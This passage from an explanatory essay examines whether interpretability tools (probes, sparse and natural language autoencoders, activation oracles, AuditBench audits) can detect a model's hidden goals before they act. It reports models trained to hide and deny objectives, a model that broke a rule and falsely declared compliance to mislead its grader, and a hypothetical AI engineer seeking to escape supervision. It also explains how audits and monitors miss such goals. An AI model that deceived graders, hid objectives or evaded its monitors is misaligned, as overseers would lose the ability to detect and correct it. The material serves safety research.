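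*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) later tested how far ahead such a warning can come. One AI agent held a secret, such as a software deployment token, and another agent pressed it to share the secret for up to 20 rounds. The same model gave in during some episodes and refused throughout others. Raghav measured how often a probe ranked a case that led to a leak above one that did not, with 0.5 as chance. For Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.96 just before the message that leaked the secret, and 0.98 on a later set of test episodes. It scored 0.75 one step earlier, and 0.53 when predicting whether the episode would ever end in a leak.

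There may have been little for the probe to read that early, because the outcome also depended on what the other agent wrote later. A simple classifier trained on the words of the conversation scored 0.93, and 0.96 on the test episodes, so the probe's success at the last moment was not mainly due to its access to activations. The probe also flagged permitted disclosures, so it was mostly detecting that the model was about to share the secret, whether or not the rules allowed it.

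Another approach is to ask a model about its goals and use a probe to judge whether the answer is honest. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts to recognise statements that a model believes to be false. They then questioned eight models that had been trained separately to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two models might give the same denial when only one was lying, so the text alone could not show which. For five of the eight models, the probe had a 90% to 99.7% chance of ranking a false denial above an honest one.

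This comes closer to reading a goal while it isn't driving behaviour, because the models were only answering questions about the goal. However, the probe detects the model's belief that its answer is false, not the goal itself. *Did you lie?* (2026) argues that lie detectors give a useful signal only when an internalised belief drives the behaviour, and it finds limited evidence of such beliefs in most of the planted-objective models it surveys. The software engineer might have an idle preference for running without supervision but not believe that it has one. It could then deny the preference honestly, and the probe would detect no lie.

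One of the eight models also shows how much the probe's accuracy depends on the active character. When the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about graphics processors towards renting from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but it behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, with false alarms on 2% of its honest ones. With free users, it caught only 2% of the denials at the same false-alarm rate, although the weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character who deals with free users in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. An inspector who tested only free accounts would have found almost nothing, and nobody knows which prompt would have the same effect for the software engineer as the enterprise prompt had here.

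## Can an audit find an objective that nobody has named?

A lie probe can check a model's denial only after somebody has asked about the right goal, and the company that runs the AI software engineer may not know what to ask. The company could instead commission an audit, in which an investigator hears only that the engineer might have an undesired objective and must work out what it is. The investigator needs tools that suggest what to look for.

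### How the tools suggest a hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of features from a model's activations. It approximates each activation *h* as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction that stands for one feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty that keeps most of the *f* values at zero. Nobody labels the features in advance. An investigator runs the suspect model on some prompts, lists the most active features, and reads the texts that activate each one most strongly to work out what it represents. If a feature for evading supervision were near the top of the list while the engineer fixed ordinary bugs, the investigator would have a lead.

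An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know from the text. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from that conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

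None of the oracle's training questions needs to be about a hidden goal, so an investigator who asks "What is this model trying to achieve?" is relying on the oracle's skill to carry over from easier questions. The investigator also has to choose the wording. Asking whether the engineer wants to avoid being switched off already names the goal, and the oracle might just guess a plausible answer.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

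‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Nothing in this loss requires the descriptions to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. To start them off in readable English, the researchers first trained both on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which another model had written. They then measured progress by the fraction of variance explained,

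1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone produced scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, which is evidence against a private code.

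Given its loss, this tool could also miss a goal that affects every activation in the same way. Suppose the engineer's wish to keep running adds the same vector *c* to every activation. The reconstructor can learn to add *c* to all its outputs, regardless of the description, so mentioning the wish would not reduce the loss. A sparse autoencoder can likewise absorb *c* into its constant *b*. Both tools learn to represent what varies between activations, so they are more likely to pick up a goal that becomes active only at certain points, such as when the model is about to reply to a user. If the goal stays in the weights and never becomes active on the prompts the investigator runs, there will be nothing about it in the activations to describe.

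An audit of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a useful hypothesis that nobody had asked about. The model sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. They suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The auditors therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they could have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle. But they knew which conversation to examine because the model had already replied in Russian.

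The same was true in an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the example is closer to a real audit than most, but anyone who read the program could already see the false declaration.

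An investigator can also use the reconstructor to test whether a description refers to something that affects the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, then had a user ask for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between them to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The effect was fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the instructions, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably on the public version of the model.

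### A model trained to please its grader

Researchers often test audits on a kind of model that has a hidden objective. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first built one for an "auditing game", in which four teams of people tried to discover the objective. It concerns reward models, which developers train to predict which replies people will like. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the main model. If the reward model wrongly favours some kind of reply, the main model can earn higher scores by exploiting the mistake.

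Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, to ones that could hurt people, such as penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and to hide why.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. After training it on the documents, they had it write several replies to each of many prompts, and another model counted how many of the biases each reply exploited. They then paired the two highest-scoring replies to each prompt with the two lowest-scoring ones. Preference training on these pairs made high-scoring replies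 more likely relative to low-scoring ones.

The researchers kept five biases out of the preference training by removing every example in which one of them had appeared or could have appeared. They later tested each of the five on 100 relevant prompts. The model exploited these biases more often after the preference training than before it, although no preference pair had rewarded it for doing so. The documents had taught it that reward models score these five behaviours highly too, and training on 46 other biases seems to have taught it to produce whatever reward models score highly.

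This is the clearest case of a generalised objective, one that applies in situations its training never included. It also shows how a model could combine something it has only read about with a motive it learned elsewhere. The software engineer might do the same on the night of the misconfigured permission if years of reward for removing obstacles had given it a motive that also applied to those protecting its own servers.

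When the researchers instead trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring replies, without comparing them with worse ones, it did not generalise to the five biases. An investigator would therefore find it hard to predict from the training examples alone whether a model had learned a broad objective or a list of habits. The five biases were also similar to the ones the model had been trained to show. Adding an unwanted film recommendation is much more like adding an unwanted population figure than like taking control of a server.

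Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to resist questioners who used strategies that Claude had devised. Afterwards, it almost never confessed its objective when asked, even to a questioner who knew the secret or could write the opening words of its reply. They also tried two indirect methods. In the original auditing game, having the model write the user's side of a conversation had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a passage that described the assistant in the third person had done so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero.

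The researchers therefore examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. They ran the model on all the prompts from the preference training, added up each feature's activity at the marker that opens the model's reply, and examined the 20 most active features. One of them, Feature 30277, was active when the model added the population of a country in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on passages about the invented Oxford study. This suggests that the model had connected these different habits with what it had read about reward models.

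The feature would have been harder to interpret for somebody who didn't already know the answer. In the original Llama, it responded mainly to text about chemistry and technology, but also about machine learning, so an investigator who looked up its usual meaning might have dismissed it. The prompts also came from training meant to bring out the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game with their model, and they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

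### Finding the cause behind an odd habit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of the reward-bias model built from Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the documents about the Oxford study. But the natural language autoencoder's verbaliser and reconstructor began as copies of the audited model, so their weights already contained whatever it had learned from those documents.

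Before the audit, the researchers looked at the descriptions for nine prompts. Some invited one of the biases, such as a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe. Others were generic, such as "What is your hidden goal?" As the autoencoder trained, the descriptions of the activation at the start of the model's reply generally mentioned reward-model biases more often, with a spike midway that they can't explain. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, and the mentions appeared even on the generic prompts.

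This is the most encouraging result from any audit for somebody who wants to read an objective before it shows in behaviour. At that point the model had not started its reply, so the descriptions did not depend on the investigator having seen an odd one. But the model had learned both to exploit the biases and to hide its reasons, and a question about hidden goals is an occasion for hiding them. The objective could therefore have been affecting the answer even when no chocolate or film recommendation appeared. The activity could also be knowledge of the study that the model recalled because of the question. As with Chalmers's example of a system that represents a war, finding the subject in an activation doesn't settle the model's attitude towards it.

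The result also depended on the layer. The mentions came from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network. Another, trained two-thirds of the way through, produced descriptions that often mentioned particular biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work on this kind of model had found a relevant feature there. An investigator with a new model would have no such work to rely on, and might choose the two-thirds point, where the same team placed the autoencoders for its general evaluations.

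In the audit, the investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original auditing game. The agent could talk to the audited model and, depending on the test, could use either kind of autoencoder or search the model's training data. It had to list the model's odd habits and identify their root cause. To succeed on the root cause, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

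Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without any access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical success, the agent first got the model to do something odd, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. It then ran the autoencoder across the reply and found descriptions of the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The tool mostly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to its cause, and did not help them find significantly more odd habits.

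Provoking a habit also shows an investigator where to look, which matters because the tool is slow. The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe more than about ten thousand tokens of a conversation. The software engineer's two years of work contain no odd line of code from which an investigator could work out which few thousand tokens to read.

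The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the audit. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier study of the same kind of model, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the study, but failed with one that wasn't. The replication is a partial exception, since Feature 30277 came from an autoencoder that wasn't trained on those documents. But nobody has tested whether an investigator could have recognised what the feature meant.

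Searching the training data was sometimes better than reading activations. Agents that could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once. The natural language autoencoder did not help these agents and was almost a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and spent most of their time there.

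That comparison also shows how well described this objective was. Nobody had told the auditors about it, but the documents had explained it to the model in detail, down to the name of a university. The verbaliser began as a copy of that model and had the vocabulary to describe what it found. If the engineer had picked up a leaning towards independence from the way graders rewarded its code, no document would have described it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar worry about backdoor triggers, which models often cannot state.

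### Fourteen behaviours instead of one

The reward-bias model is only one target, and researchers have studied it so often that they know which layer and which token to examine. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a geopolitical power. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it, which gave four models for each behaviour.

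An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. At the end of each one, the agent could name up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them was right. This standard is generous, since an investigation could count as a success even if nine of the ten suggestions were wrong. Every model also had something to find, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

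Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in about 37% of its investigations. It easily found behaviours that appeared in almost every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that appeared only in a particular context, because it never saw them happen.

The best tools used only the suspect's inputs and outputs, and succeeded more than half the time. In these tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them through the suspect and gives the agent the results. One suspect praised any work by researchers at Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. The agent had this suspect write messages as a user would, and because its training conversations had involved people from Anthropic, some of the messages began by mentioning that the writer worked there. When the agent sent these messages back to the suspect, the mention of Anthropic triggered the lavish praise.

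Tools that read the audited model's internals had mixed results. Activation oracles did best. In models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the oracles beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from zero to 88%. In other cases their answers were too vague or unreliable to be useful. Steering helped with six behaviours, and sparse autoencoders helped less often.

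One success with a sparse autoencoder is particularly relevant to goals that are not yet driving behaviour, because the agent formed its hypothesis from the model's internals before provoking the behaviour. The agent received a list of the features that had been most active across 50 generic prompts. For a model that opposed AI regulation, the list included groups of features about AI governance, regulation and safety policy. The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions on regulation, then asked it questions that could confirm this. A similar list for the software engineer might include features about supervision or shutdown, but the investigator could not safely test the resulting guess by giving the system a real chance to escape.

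Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output, on its own, contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well but barely helped the agent. Often the agent used a good tool only five to ten times and then went back to questioning the model. It also followed false leads, because lists of features included many irrelevant ones and some tools made harmless models look suspicious. Sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but mistook it for an ordinary quirk. An investigator could therefore look at readable evidence of a goal in a network and fail to recognise it.

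Before the training against confession, models that had learned their behaviour from documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models that had learned from example conversations. The document-trained models were also much easier to audit after that training. This fits the worry that the Oxford documents made the reward-bias model unusually easy to read. A preference that came from neither descriptions nor examples might be harder to find than anything in AuditBench.

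### When there is nothing to provoke

The black-box agent succeeded only when it got the model to misbehave, because it had no other evidence. The agents with natural language autoencoders usually needed one odd reply, which they then used the autoencoders to explain. The descriptions of the reward-bias model on generic prompts and the list of features about regulation needed no misbehaviour at the time of the reading. But training had already taught the reward-bias model to exploit the biases in its replies. The model that opposed AI regulation had learned its behaviour from invented documents, and the researchers had checked that it showed this behaviour in relevant conversations. An overt saboteur, the kind of model Anthropic used in January 2026 to test its own audits, is even easier to detect because an auditor can see its harmful actions.

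Developers have to decide how much to trust their audits without knowing a real model's objectives in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's conduct generally is very unlikely, partly because the company's alignment assessment would probably have found it. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report argues instead that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The engineer's preference for running without supervision would be context-specific, since it would affect conduct only when an opportunity arose.

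Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

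The review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not a second audit of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their reason for agreeing that the risk was low also provides little reassurance about goals that have never driven behaviour. If a model is safe mainly because it couldn't succeed in causing harm, its safety is little evidence of what it would want to do once it could.

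For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain fully how networks work by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Turning activations into text has been more successful, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

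Much of this newer work investigates past incidents to try to establish what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A complete explanation of the software engineer's network might have revealed an idle preference for running unsupervised before it had any effect. A monitor could miss that preference for two years and still detect it on the night of the misconfigured permission, when the model began to consider its new options. The company might then have very little time to respond, since the probe in Raghav's experiment gave a reliable warning only just before a leak.

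## How could a reading be wrong, in either direction?

An inspector might report that the company's AI software engineer would prefer to run unsupervised when it has no such preference, or might miss the preference when it exists. Behaviour usually exposes both kinds of mistake eventually, but it can't if the goal has never affected any output. An inspector therefore has to know beforehand how readings tend to go wrong.

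### When a probe reads something else

A probe trained on a model's choices may detect what an option is about rather than how much the model values it. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues compared their probe with one trained on a text encoder's output.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that a flexible probe could learn a task on its own, so its success might reveal little about the network. To check for this, they introduced control tasks, which give every word in the vocabulary a random label. The network cannot have represented these labels, so a probe can only predict them by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe is more convincing if it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. Someone inspecting the software engineer could likewise give each topic a random value and see whether the probe learns those values too. This would catch a probe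 that memorises topics, but a simple probe that only recognises, say, legal vocabulary might still pass.

Auditors can also compare a reading with one from a network that has learned nothing, and so has no goals to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Auditors who don't know which goal to look for can make the same mistake. If they test for 50 possible goals, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model has none of the goals.

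*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating an analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If *k* of *B* random copies score at least as well as the real network, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 copies, none of which match the real network, this is about 1%. One of its tests used BERT, an early language model, and probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Another test used a small model and the names of places. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude from the word embeddings, which are the numbers a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and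 the trained layers did only modestly better than the random ones.

Much of a probe's score may therefore come from the words in the input. If a probe gives "the operators will shut you down tonight" the same score in the AI software engineer and in a copy with random weights, the score doesn't reflect a preference. If the scores differ, training has contributed something, but that might only be knowledge about shutdowns.

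### A preference readout that fell from 95% to 65%

Mistakes in testing can also make a probe look much better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects earlier results from the same project. Kirin tested whether a model's activations revealed which of two replies a person had preferred. The model was a looped transformer that passes every token through the same stack of layers four times. The preferences were human, not the model's own, but the method closely resembles the one an inspector would use.

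The first version reported that a small network, the evaluator, picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, and that a linear probe was right 84.5% of the time. When remeasured, the figures were 64.7% and 61.5%. Picking the longer reply is right about 52% of the time, so the activations contain some information about preference, but far less than Kirin first reported.

The evaluator's score was too high because Kirin had always shown it the preferred reply first during testing, and it had a strong bias towards whichever reply came first. When Kirin swapped the replies, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be its score when reply *a* comes first, with a positive score meaning that it favours *a*. Then

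*s*(*a*, *b*) = ½[*s*(*a*, *b*) − *s*(*b*, *a*)] + ½[*s*(*a*, *b*) + *s*(*b*, *a*)].

The first part depends on which reply is which, and the second is the bias towards the first position. The corrected accuracy uses only the first part. Kirin had originally checked for an order effect by swapping 100 pairs, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.94. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this result was less reassuring than it seemed.

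The linear probe had a different problem. Kirin had made two examples from each pair of replies, the difference between their activations and that difference with its sign reversed, then split the examples at random between training and testing. Many test examples were therefore sign-reversed copies of training examples, and a probe of this kind that gets one right automatically gets the other right.

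A similar leak affected a probe that read one reply at a time, and its accuracy was 21.75%, well below chance. Kirin took this as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies, but has now withdrawn that evidence. An intermediate correction then went too far the other way and put the linear probe's accuracy four to five points too low, because it cut off the ends of long conversations and made about 8% of the pairs identical.

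An inspector can check for some of these faults without knowing the right answers. For 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favoured whichever reply came first in both orders, which is suspicious regardless of which reply people preferred. The same check would work on options the software engineer has never faced, but it would not show how accurate the readings were.

### Descriptions with invented details

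Natural language autoencoders give readings in plain English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these descriptions against the text the model had been reading, they found a substantial rate of false claims. The rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other ways. For example, when the text concerned Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

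The descriptions were right more often about the general subject than about details such as names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims from a description usually made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

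All of these checks concerned claims about the input, and nobody can check a claim about what a model wants in the same way. If a description of the engineer's activations reads "wanting to avoid a shutdown", the theme of shutdown may be correct while the wanting is an invented detail.

A true description can also mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, which an inspector might have taken for a plan to deceive the user. But the references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. Evidence from another method suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied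 mainly on its own result.

The researchers also used the descriptions to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. The autoencoder had probably picked up this subject, and the grading had counted it as suspicion by the model.

### Several explanations for one network

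Even accurate measurements may fit more than one account of what a network is doing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search almost exhaustively for possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

One small network contained 85 different parts that could each compute XOR perfectly alone. Each part had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each one in the network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons. When they repeated the experiment with many other small networks, the first method, finding a part that works alone and then interpreting it, never gave exactly one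 interpretation.

Language models are very different from these toy networks. The number of explanations fell as the networks learned more tasks at once, up to four, which is encouraging for a model that does thousands of things. But the number rose steeply with the size of the network.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several explanations of a network might not matter for some purposes, since they can all predict what it does. But it matters a great deal for a goal that has never driven behaviour, because explanations that agree about every past input may disagree about a new one.

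Suppose the software engineer reports faults for two reasons. State *A* turns on when it judges that the operators would want to know, and state *B* turns on when it expects somebody to check. It reports if either state is on. So far, every real fault has turned on both states, and nothing else has turned on either. If an inspector disables one state, the engineer still reports every fault, so the other state seems to explain the reports. But if *B* were the only reason, an engineer that expected nobody to check would stay silent on the night of the misconfigured permission.

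*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a network with this structure. Turning on one state at a time helps the inspector find the right explanation, while choosing the simplest doesn't, because "only *A*" and "only *B*" are equally simple. If the inspector turns on *A* when there is no fault, the engineer makes a report, which "only *B*" doesn't predict. Turning on *B* alone rules out "only *A*" in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both states. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which states to separate.

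To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They test the map by taking a variable's value from one input, inserting it while the network processes another, and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. Passing the test is then no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

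With maps that flexible, an inspector could match the engineer's network to an algorithm with a hidden motive as easily as to one without it, provided both algorithms gave the outputs seen so far. Sutter and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise if the maps have to be simple, for example linear. They also found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as a model trained, so a match with a simple map carries information about what the network has learned.

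Deciding how simple the maps should be is difficult. Networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, which very simple maps would miss. Requiring simple maps still rules out some explanations, and further interventions can rule out more, but more than one may remain.

### How an inspector could miss a goal

Tools that read activations can find only what a model computes on the inputs somebody gives it. If a concept becomes active on a fraction *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent test inputs all leave it inactive is

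(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a concept is active on one input in 100,000, an inspector who runs 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A million prompts would almost certainly be enough, but only if they resemble the ones the model will receive later. If none of the test prompts involves an unguarded server, for example, the concept may never be active on prompts of that kind, and running more of them won't help.

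The concept may also be active in a layer that nobody reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Descriptions at the end of that line suggested that the model already planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to suggest "mouse" and steered the model with the difference, but this changed the rhyme only about half the time. They think the plan may have had more influence in a different layer or been spread over several tokens.

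Work on backdoors doesn't identify one best layer either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites one study in which models finished representing a trigger within the first quarter of their layers, and another in which the weights of backdoored and clean models were much easier to tell apart in late layers than in early ones.

Disabling part of a network can also produce a false negative. If an inspector removes a suspected goal and the outputs stay the same, the goal may seem to have no influence. But another part of the network may have taken over, as *A* does when somebody disables *B*. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

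### What the theorems about backdoors cover

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that it is possible to deliberately build backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect, even with access to all the weights. This means no efficient inspection method can work on every possible network, but it doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces such backdoors.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers are much more limited if they can only install a backdoor through the labels in the training data. To install one, the attacker gives a training procedure some inputs labelled as triggers and others labelled as harmless. If the backdoor works, the trained model recognises triggers it never saw in training, so the procedure has learned the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run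 the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With a much harder rule that depended on all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at chance, about 50%. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule.

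The defender in this argument already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from discovering that a backdoor exists. In another experiment, the defender had to find examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases, but usually failed with the number of examples available when ten phrases had to appear together.

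In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a different problem, which they frame as a game. An attacker picks a function that answers yes or no, then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker makes a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the first on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

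The defender's chances depend on how complex the functions can be. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If *d* is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million, then *dε* is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If they differ on one input in 1,000, *dε* is 1 and the defender may do no better than guess.

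Rarer deviations are easier to catch, because a function that departs from a simple pattern on very few inputs has to be strange. The defender can learn several new functions from samples of the suspect's ordinary answers and compare their outputs with the suspect's on the input in question. If most of them differ from the suspect's, the input is probably the trigger. But a neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, this method would be guaranteed to work only for deviations rarer than roughly one input in billions.

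Neither result is much evidence about a goal that nobody planted. Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples, and an inspector has no examples of a never-exercised goal at work. Retraining the system wouldn't necessarily reproduce the goal either. The three-feature system's preference for control, for example, came from a random starting weight that could be different in another run. A leaning that the software engineer picked up from its training text is more likely to reappear, but the inspector would still have to recognise it.

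Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that cooperates only while it seems to be in training. They explain that the analogy breaks down because their bound requires a randomly drawn trigger. If the software engineer has a goal that nobody planted, its trigger would be something like an unguarded server, which would result from how the model developed and not from a random draw. A defence that learns a new function is also doubtful here, because if ordinary learning produced the goal, learning again might produce it too, and the new function would then match the one being checked.

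They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches its answer. One of their examples is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Treating one rare input differently usually takes an unusually long series of tests, so under certain conditions a defender can detect the trigger by counting them. Nobody has an equally reliable count for a language model. Even such a count might show nothing unusual if the engineer would evaluate an unguarded server with the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary tasks.

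They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce provably undetectable hiding, though it could easily produce a network that is hard to understand. The impossibility proofs are therefore not a strong reason to expect an unplanted goal to be invisible. But the more favourable theorems don't show that anybody could find it.

### How much a positive or clean reading is worth

The value of a reading also depends on how common the goal is. Suppose that 1% of models like the software engineer would prefer to run unsupervised, and that a reading detects this preference in 80% of the models that have it but also wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't.

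Among 10,000 such models, 100 have the preference and the reading flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models have the preference, or about 14%. The remaining 9,425 models get a clean reading, and 20 of them have the preference, or about 0.2%. In general, if *p* is the share of models with the goal, *d* is now the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

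*P*(goal | positive) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and

*P*(goal | clean) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

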